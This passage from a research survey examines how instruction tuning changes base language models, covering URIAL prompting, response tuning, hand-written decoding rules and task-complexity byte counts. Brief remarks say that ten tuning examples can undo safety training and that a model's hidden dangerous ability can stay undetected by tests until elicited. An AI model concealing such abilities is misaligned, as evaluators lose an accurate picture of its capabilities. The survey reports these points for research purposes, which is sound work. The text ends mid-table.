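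*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a method that works without changing the model's parameters. It puts about a thousand tokens of fixed text before the user's request. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives sample answers to three requests. These ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers engage with the question, list numbered points where that suits, and end with a summary. The answer about torture offers comfort and other suggestions instead of instructions. Given this text followed by a new request, a base model tends to continue the pattern.

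GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its released instruct version. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for Llama-2-70B-chat. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47 but well above the 2.90 it scored without any examples. Style accounts for much of that gain. Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18 when the examples had plain, brief answers and no description of the assistant preceded them.

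Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token to find out why a prompt could do so much. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in its answers, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer up to that point, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had only supervised tuning, gave similar results.

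The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had started, so these percentages don't mean that it could have written 77.7% of the response itself. Once an answer begins "Thank you for asking! The", almost any language model will continue it as an answer. The two models also disagreed on the other 22.3% of tokens, which is about 45 tokens in a 200-token response. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the weak program's other moves to change, and how.

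Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models, including the unreleased base version of GPT-4. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, released assistant | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, released assistant |
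|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat the released assistant only for Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. For the other models, the assistant was clearly ahead. Most of these assistants also had preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't measure the value of instruction tuning alone.

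A fairer comparison gives a model the same examples either in its prompt or as training data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods gave Mistral-7B almost identical first-turn scores, and training on even three examples worked. Beyond 50, adding examples continued to improve the results of training but not of prompting. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better at first, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up.

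Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less than they seemed to. Lin and colleagues had always chosen the model's most probable next token and penalised tokens already used. With those settings and no examples, the second version of the Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the instruct version. With more random sampling, the base model's score dropped sharply, while the instruct model's barely changed. So post-training, among other things, made the model reliably produce acceptable answers, which it could already produce under favourable conditions.

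### Responses without instructions

LIMA and URIAL both give the model requests paired with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed this pairing in *response tuning*. They trained on the 1,030 responses in the later version of LIMA, which includes 30 conversations, but replaced every instruction with an empty string. The loss was the average of −log p(response | empty string), so the model never saw a question about tiramisu paired with an answer about tiramisu during this training.

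In the test, the model received instructions as usual. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where 50% would mean the two performed equally well. The untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the response-tuned model won 43.7% and the base model won 4.7%.

Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first was the wording of the chat template. When they replaced its labels with meaningless letters, the win rate was still 41.8%. The second was that some responses contained the missing instructions, since people often begin an answer by restating the question. GPT-4 found 99 such responses and rewrote them, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed, at 43.3%.

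Their own explanation is that the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, but gives all such responses too little probability to write them. They tested this by drawing two instruction-response pairs at random from Alpaca and checking whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

where the other response comes from the second pair. Chance would give 50%. The untuned Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. OLMo scored 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Instruction tuning had not improved this ability at all.

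An example with invented numbers shows how this could make response tuning work. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives a weight of 1,000 to the continuation "Give me a recipe for cake", 10 to a tiramisu recipe, and 1 to an explanation of photosynthesis. The model will most likely write the request for cake. Suppose response tuning then makes everything that looks like an answer 1,000 times more probable relative to everything else. The weights become 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000, so the tiramisu recipe is now the most likely continuation. The base model already gave the recipe ten times the weight of the photosynthesis explanation, so the training didn't have to teach it that difference.

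The ranking test is easy because a random other response is usually about a different subject. A model could pass by matching topics, regardless of whether a response was accurate or the right length. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every added token, so a short wrong response can score higher than a long right one. This may explain some of the failures. The result supports the claim that base models can roughly identify what kind of text answers a request, but it doesn't show how well they distinguish good answers from nearly good ones.

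Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning barely changed the average log probability per token of responses in an instruction dataset, given their prompts. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because an average over a long response can hide a large change at its start. If the first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the average over 200 tokens moves by only 0.02, but the model begins an answer half the time instead of once in a hundred tries. Lin and colleagues did find the largest differences between base and tuned models in the first few tokens.

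An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar study with newer models and human raters. They trained the models on three datasets, using either the full instruction-response pairs or only the responses, and had three students rate the answers to AlpacaEval's requests. The table gives the share of answers the students found unacceptable, with full pairs before the slash and responses only after it.

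| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca (52,000) | Dolly (15,000) | LIMA (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% / 2% | 3% / 13% | 7% / 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 1% / 5% | 3% / 16% | 5% / 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 1% / 5% | 4% / 11% | 3% / 5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 8% / 13% | 7% / 18% | 14% / 17% |

After response tuning, base models that had almost never given an acceptable answer gave one at least 82% of the time in every case. This confirms the main result without an AI judge. However, leaving out the instructions during training raised the failure rate in all twelve combinations, and by a factor of five in some, which a win rate near 50% may not reveal.

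Leaving out the requests also works in a prompt. When An and colleagues removed them from the URIAL prompt and kept only the sample answers, the base models scored about as well as with the full version.

### Poems, sums and chess

Response tuning still shows the model the kind of answer it should give. To remove that too, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on a single narrow task, with instructions included, and tested them on ordinary requests. Each of the five datasets had 374 to 1,000 examples. The table shows win rates against a model tuned on LIMA.

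| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A model trained only on poems still wrote ordinary prose when the request called for it. But the training left small traces. The model tuned on maths problems often ended its answers on other subjects with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how that dataset marks a final result. The closer a request was to a maths problem, the more closely the answer followed the dataset's style.

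Chess was the exception. Models tuned on chess games answered almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in so few ways that the model could learn the opening moves without regard to the request. Unlike the other datasets, the chess data also contain no requests in plain language. The input is just the two players' ratings, so the model gets no practice in responding to instructions.

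These answers were often poor. Asked how US states got their names, one of the tuned models traced Kentucky to a "Col. James Kent", which is false. A win rate of 23% also means losing more than three quarters of comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model that was itself tuned on only 1,030 examples. Even so, training on a narrow task changed the model's behaviour far outside that task. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes a base model for one purpose should also test it as a general chatbot, because it may follow instructions unrelated to that purpose.

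The training text doesn't need to contain requests. An and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles and got an average quality score of 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for the one tuned on LIMA's responses. But GPT-4o had first rewritten the passages in a friendly, conversational tone, so the model was still learning from an assistant's style. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) report in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* that base models of up to 70 billion parameters learned to follow instructions from text without any instruction-related content.

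### Three rules written by hand

If so many kinds of training have this effect, the change they make may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change themselves. They left Llama-2-7B untrained and multiplied its probability for each next token w, given the text x so far, by a second probability that came from hand-written rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

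Z(x) is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r, so the method multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by e^r and rescales the results. A score of 0 has no effect before rescaling, and a score of −6 makes a token about 400 times less likely relative to tokens with a score of 0.

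The three rules set the scores as follows.

1. The end marker gets a score of 15 × (length of the response so far) / 250. After 50 tokens this multiplies its probability by about 20, and after 100 tokens by about 400, so the response soon stops.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. The rule lowers "I", "We" and "should", which the base model used when it wrongly declined to answer, and the characters that make up the chat markers. It slightly raises an exclamation mark, line breaks and the symbols for lists and headings.
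3. Every token that the response already contains gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to a bit under a quarter and discourages repetition.

With these rules, the untrained model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned one, slightly more than models trained on poems or maths problems did. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second, and 14.3% without the third.

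The rules apply the same scores whether the user asks for a biography or an explanation of kickball, so whatever makes an answer fit the question must come from the base model. This is the most direct evidence in the series that the base model connects requests with answers before tuning. It's less direct evidence about what tuning does, because the rules reproduce part of tuning's effect but tuning may produce that effect in a different way. The researchers also chose the rules by trial on 56 practice requests, so they put some of their own knowledge of good answers into the scores. Of the three responses they print, they consider only the one about kickball really good.

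### What the pairs add

If pretraining supplies the connection, what are the instructions in instruction tuning for? An and colleagues found the clearest answer with InFoBench, a set of 500 requests, each with a list of separate requirements. They measured the share of requirements each model met after training on Alpaca.

| Base model | Untuned | Responses only | Full pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
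| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Tuning on responses alone brought 80% to 90% of the improvement that came from tuning on instruction-response pairs. For example, the models were asked for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by a semicolon. Llama tuned on pairs followed this format. Llama tuned on responses alone wrote suitable questions with keywords in brackets, but put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

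For many uses that would be a failure, and small differences in how often a model meets each requirement grow when a request has several. If a model met each requirement independently at the rates above for Llama, it would fully satisfy a request with five requirements 27% of the time after training on pairs and 16% after training on responses.

Training on instruction-response pairs also helps a model learn when a response is appropriate. An and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 LIMA examples and tested the models on harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 80% of them after training on pairs and 72% after training on responses alone, so it could largely match refusals to harmful requests without having been trained on the pairing. Mistral-7B refused 69% after training on pairs but only 41% after training on responses alone.

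Experiments with prompts suggest the same. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three sample answers without their questions, and it scored 6.83 on MT-Bench, almost the same as with full question-answer pairs (6.95). With six examples, it scored 7.81 with full pairs and 6.98 with answers alone. The team had picked the extra three pairs for their scores on this benchmark, which gives the full pairs some advantage. But when they matched each of the six answers with the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13. The model clearly uses the connection between question and answer when the prompt provides one, even if it can do without it.

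### How far the evidence goes

All these experiments start from models trained on a great deal of text in which people answer questions. An and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange threads could teach a model how answers relate to requests. Developers have also deliberately added instruction data to the training of many newer base models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 maths questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an attempt to answer. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time without any template, examples or tuning. The team calls these models "SFT-like" and suspects that Qwen's developers trained them on questions joined to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted answers least often without a template, and seemed to the team to be a nearly pure base model.

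A model like Qwen2.5 needs no further training to answer maths questions, but only because the relevant training probably happened earlier. The results on OLMo are therefore more informative. An and colleagues also found that response tuning worked on an OLMo model, with a 37% win rate, so deliberate instruction data can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary forum threads could still be part of it, since nobody would expect a model to answer questions if it had never read an answer to one.

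AI judges may also give too much credit for style. An and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite the responses in Dolly and LIMA to be clearer, better organised and friendlier. Models trained on the rewritten responses won between 53% and 70% of comparisons with models trained on the originals. Some of that improvement is a real benefit to the reader, but it also means a model can score much better on these benchmarks by sounding like an assistant. The human ratings and the InFoBench results show that the main effect is not due to tone alone.

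The bigger limitation is that these studies use a weak standard for "following instructions." Hewitt and colleagues regard a win rate above 10% as typical of models that give reasonable responses. A model can reach that level with responses that stay on the subject and stop in time. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the ability to do a familiar task from the ability to obey an instruction that conflicts with it, and notes that the early studies of instruction tuning mainly tested whether models could do new tasks. If a user asks a multiple-choice question and requests the letter of a wrong option, a model that gives the correct letter has shown that it knows the subject but has ignored the request.

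In a more recent experiment, the two abilities moved in opposite directions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a run much like the maths tuning of Hewitt and colleagues, but on a stronger model. Qwen2.5-14B-Base trained only on maths problems with written-out reasoning. After 40 training steps, three separate models that score answer quality all rated its responses to the AlpacaEval requests higher than before, but its score for meeting the precise requirements in IFEval fell from 49.0% to 35.4%.

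## How much does instruction tuning add to what pretraining taught?

If a thousand examples or three hand-written rules can make a base model answer requests, the model must already have most of what it needs to answer them. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test a broad version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They write that a "model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. By alignment they mean both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They add that if the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

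Most of the hypothesis's key terms are vague. Llama-2-7B solves 3.7% of a set of school maths problems, and its chat version solves 23%. A supporter can say that the base model already had the capability and tuning brought it out, while a critic can reply that a model that fails 96% of the problems doesn't have the capability. The hypothesis gives no way to decide between them. "Format" is also vague, because writing out a calculation step by step is a way of laying out an answer but also makes the answer more likely to be right. Whether a set of examples is large enough depends on how well the model has to perform.

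Some of the later dispute is therefore about what the hypothesis means. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) divides it into three claims: that a model learns all its knowledge in pretraining, that post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, after which more examples don't help. The first and third are stronger than the original, which allowed for some learning after pretraining and didn't include saturation.

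### More examples, higher scores

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or until the dataset ran out. They used supervised tuning only, and tested the models on school maths, programming, IFEval and "multihop" questions, which require joining two facts. In every case the scores roughly followed a power law:

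P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Under such a law, ten times as many examples always multiplies the score by the same factor, 10^(1/b). For Llama-3-8B on maths, b is 7.66 and the factor is 1.35. The published constants for Llama-3-8B give these scores:

| Test and training data | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Gain from ten times the data |
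|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| Multihop questions | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer (requests with many constraints) | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly (general requests) | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |
| Programming | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |

A hundred examples clearly weren't enough for maths and multihop questions. The maths curve reaches 62% with all 7,500 examples. Programming and general requests fit the hypothesis better, because the first hundred examples brought the model most of the way to its score at a thousand. All of these curves must flatten eventually. The maths curve, for example, would otherwise pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

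A rising curve also doesn't show whether the extra examples taught the model anything new. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that scores can improve with more data both when training brings out an existing ability and when it teaches a new one. For further evidence, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes on maths and multihop questions by type. Formatting mistakes fell sharply over the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. So the later gains didn't come only from better formatting, although a model might still have been learning to use reasoning skills from pretraining more reliably.

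The study's most damaging result for the hypothesis is that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, strongly preferred the answers of a less accurate model. The team tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. On multihop questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model. A lightly tuned model's high win rate, which is the main evidence for the hypothesis from LIMA and the prompting method URIAL, may therefore hide a large difference in ability.

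The same study also shows how much pretraining matters. After 1,000 maths examples, the fitted curves put Llama-2-7B at about 15% and Llama-2-70B at about 61%. The smaller model would need nearly 5 million examples to reach 61% if its curve continued unchanged.

### Bringing out abilities with more and more training

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for the Tulu 3 and OLMoE models, agrees with part of the hypothesis. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) argues that post-training draws out a great deal of ability that a base model has but can't readily show, a view he calls the elicitation theory. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, though the developers left most of the pretraining unchanged.

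He doesn't think this makes post-training superficial. A few thousand examples can raise scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which he says is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA alone. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can also lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests, which he considers a deep change in behaviour.

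Lambert has also become less sure of his own theory. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an earlier post in his newsletter Interconnects, treats the success of reinforcement learning as the best argument for the theory, because a few thousand problems achieved more than millions of supervised maths examples had. In the November 2026 version of the book, he expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek-R1, which made this kind of reinforcement learning famous, used about 147,000 GPU hours on it, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. By 2026, a single reinforcement learning research experiment could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

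This is a good objection to the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it, because they counted reinforcement learning as part of alignment. It applies much less to instruction tuning, which Lambert himself describes as teaching format and giving the model a basis for following instructions.

### What restyling alone can do

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final output layer turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The team trained only the output layer of a Llama-2 base model, keeping the other layers fixed, to bring its next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Llama-2-chat. The altered model processes text exactly as before up to the output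 layer, so only its scores for the next token can change. They call whatever the model gains this way superficial knowledge.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Harmful responses | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| With the new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| With the new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
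| Llama-2-13B-chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer removed all the harmful responses and reduced a separate measure of toxic language to zero. It recovered 53% of the maths gain for the smaller model and 62% for the larger one. The base and chat models differed most at the start of a response, as Lin and colleagues had also found. The new layer closed nearly the whole gap there, but less of it later in the response.

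One test problem shows how restyling can help and where it falls short. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the right quantity, and got $204, $160 and $330, but it added these incorrectly and answered $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

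Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong total to missing deeper knowledge. But choosing to multiply also looks like reasoning, and the model did so only after its style changed. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a different opening can lead to a different method. Style and reasoning are therefore harder to separate than the experiment's two categories imply.

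Not every small dataset is enough, even if tuning is superficial in this sense. Llama-2-7B tuned on LIMA, which has only 13 training requests with harmful or toxic content, gave harmful responses 84% of the time, more often than before tuning. A superficial change can also be large, since the output layer of Llama-2-7B alone has about 131 million weights. The comparison can't show which stage of training made the chat models safe, because they are released assistants.

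### The length of the shortest program

Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis have pointed to small training sets, small changes in a model's weights, and prompts that change no weights at all. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found a way to compare all three in bits.

They start by defining a task as a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. For school maths, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the rule gives 1 to "five" and 0 to a wrong answer. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* at a given score is then:

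C(task, score) = the length of the shortest program that reaches at least that score

For 90% on school maths, this is presumably enormous, because the program has to understand English, plan a solution and calculate it without outside help. The second definition gives the program a language model to work with:

C(task, score | model) = the length of the shortest program that reaches at least that score when it can use the model's weights

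The model's weights don't count towards the program's length. If the model can already do most of the task, the program might need only a few lines to load it and show it what kind of answer to give. The difference between the program's length without the model and its length with the model is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, even at a high score, the program is long without the model and short with it.

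No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many Python programs and recorded the length and score of each. A working program of 5,000 bits proves that the shortest one is no longer than 5,000 bits. The lengths exclude the code of Python libraries, which anyone adapting a model would use anyway.

### Prompts, datasets and adapters as programs

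The three familiar ways of adapting a model become three kinds of program.

| Method | What the program contains | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Unpacks them, puts them before each question and runs the model |
| Small dataset | Compressed training examples | Unpacks them, trains the model on them and then answers |
| Adapter | A set of extra weights, usually 16 bits each | Adds them to the model and answers |

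The compression uses the language model itself. Storing a token takes as many bits as its loss in instruction tuning, computed with a base-2 logarithm. If a model gave each token of a 200-token example a probability of 0.5, the example would take 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store.

The length counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. The adapters were trained on all 395,000 examples in a maths dataset, but only their final weights count. Task complexity measures how much information must still be added to a model, which can be very little even when finding that information took a great deal of data and computing power.

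### The results in bytes

The experiments used three open base models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Most of the experiments used each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining. This answers part of a common objection to such studies, because the Olmo developers added most of their deliberate instruction data later, in mid-training.

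| Base model | Task | Length in bits | Length in bytes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | School maths | 4,358 | 545 | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | School maths | 1.2 million | about 150,000 | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 3,992 | 499 | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B | School maths | 5 million | 625,000 | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | 25 million | 3.1 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3 | School maths | 50 billion | 6.2 billion | 58.4% |

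(BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation. Without help, Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6.)

Without any adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems in the first row. A 545-byte program raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the Python script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits (463 bytes). If this program was one of them, the examples in it took up only 654 bits (about 82 bytes).

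The team tried the same methods on a version of Olmo 3 7B with random, untrained weights. The best scores were 1.1% on maths and 26.6% on IFEval, where even gibberish can satisfy some rules, such as a ban on commas. The programs alone therefore can't explain the scores reached with trained weights.

The other rows give less support to the idea that tuning is superficial. SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of 6.2 billion bytes, which is about the size of a whole new copy of the model, with each of its 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits.

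For Olmo 3 7B, reaching the best IFEval score took five times as many bits as reaching the best maths score. IFEval mostly tests form, so this is the reverse of what we might expect if instruction tuning mainly taught format. But the two best scores aren't equally hard to reach, and the IFEval training examples came from another model's answers, so a better training set might reduce the difference.

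Vergara-Browne and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the post-trained models. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) hardly improved these models' scores. The base version of Olmo 3 7B had needed a program 500 times as long to reach its best score on maths, and one 2,500 times as long on IFEval. The team concludes that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

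Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. None of the programs tested on the base model came near the higher scores, so for this model post-training did more than make existing abilities easier to use.

### How this answers the critics

The main reply to Raghavendra and colleagues and to Lambert is that task complexity is defined for a particular score. They took the hypothesis to mean that performance should stop improving after a few examples, and found that it often doesn't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree with the finding but see no conflict with the hypothesis, since a task may need very little information for a good score and far more for a slightly better one. For Olmo 3 32B, raising the maths score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and still longer programs brought no substantial improvement.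 Raghavendra and colleagues' power laws describe the same kind of trade-off, with the number of examples in place of program length in bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer is a poor way to find short programs. When they tried it on Olmo 3 7B, it gave long programs with low scores, while other methods gave shorter programs with higher scores. A task that is hard to learn through the output layer may still be easy to bring out with a prompt. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single layer can extract it.

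The same reasoning applies to estimates based on how much the weights change. BitDelta, a 2024 compression method, stores the difference between a base model and a tuned one in about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. But a program can rebuild the tuned model from its training set, and the largest training set in the experiments takes up only 30 million bits. A small set of examples can therefore change billions of weights without adding billions of bits of information.

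These are good answers, but they leave a hypothesis that hardly any single result could refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high a score must be, because they know of no principled place to draw the line. The hypothesis also no longer separates format from capability. If 500 bytes of examples somehow taught a model an entirely new skill, that skill would count as superficial too.

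### Eliciting or teaching

Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, intended to help separate abilities that training brings out from those it teaches. They record how many bits the model needs to encode each training example just before training on it, add these up, and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. Suppose four examples take 10, 4, 2 and 2 bits, and the finished model needs 2 bits for each new one. Subtracting 8 from the total of 18 shows that the model has absorbed 10 bits of information that it can use on new cases. If the labels were random, the result would be about zero, however long the training lasted.

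Their simple mathematical models suggest how one example can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it already knows how to do all three, it needs only one example to learn which the user wants. But when a skill consists of many separate pieces, the model has to see most of them before it can do well on new cases. Models learn format quickly at the start of training, which complicates the measurement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer.

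*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to real language models. It reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock much of its best performance.

### What the byte counts leave open

The lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are upper limits, and evidence suggests that much shorter programs exist. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap that full tuning closes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes, that controlled fixed random changes throughout Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised tuning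 raised it only to 83%.

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised tuning needs more capacity than training with a reward because it trains the model to copy everything in an example, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A reward carries far less information, all of it about whether the model succeeded. If they are right, the length of a program that copies examples overstates how much the model needed to learn.

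The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is weak evidence about base models, because that model had already been through post-training. Part of the gain may also come from learning the format. In a second set of experiments with a different prompt template, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The improvement was larger on the harder problems in MATH-500, from 64.6% to 74.6%.

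The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which complicates the comparison between base and finished models. A model trained on material for a test needs less of a prompt to do well on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the drop to 10,000 bits, so they also compared the models on translation and a language inference dataset. The drop also includes the effects of every stage of Olmo 3's post-training after SFT, and of mid-training if the base model here was also taken from before that stage. Nobody has yet published the same curves for an SFT-only checkpoint, which would show how much of the drop comes from instruction tuning.

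A short program can still change a model's behaviour in important ways. Refusing harmful requests is superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition, and they cite earlier work in which tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. A small change can also reverse most of this damage. When they attached their trained output layer to a model damaged in this way, the model recovered 88% of the lost effect.

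Donoway and colleagues warn that, before tuning, a model with a hidden dangerous ability can score as low on a test as a model without it. Someone with little data and computing power may then be able to bring out the hidden ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help developers decide whether to release a model's weights, by showing how much the weights shorten the shortest program for a harmful task. But that calculation needs the length of the shortest program without the model, and they have no good way to estimate it.

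## What changes inside the model?

A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers can compare them part by part. Most comparisons so far suggest that tuning adjusts parts the base model already had.

The largest OLMo 2 model has 64 layers. Each layer adds to the *activations*, the numbers that the model keeps for each token. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *neurons* respond to patterns in the current token's activations.

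The simplest way to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version is to subtract one's weights from the other's. The differences are usually small, and *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this similarity. Researchers can also give both models the same text and compare the activations at each layer, or measure how strongly the words of an instruction influence the response. They can also look for *directions* in the activations. If true statements produce different activations from false ones in a consistent way, the average difference is a direction that stands for truth in that model, and researchers can check whether it remains after tuning.

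### The last layers differ most

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tuned Mistral, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, had only supervised tuning. Some of the OLMo 2 checkpoints may also have had later stages of training, given the study's mistake about OLMo-2-Instruct.

| Measure | What it shows | Result |
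|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether both models treat the same inputs as alike (1 means the same pattern) | OLMo 2 32B: above 0.98 up to layer 56, about 0.94 in the last layer |
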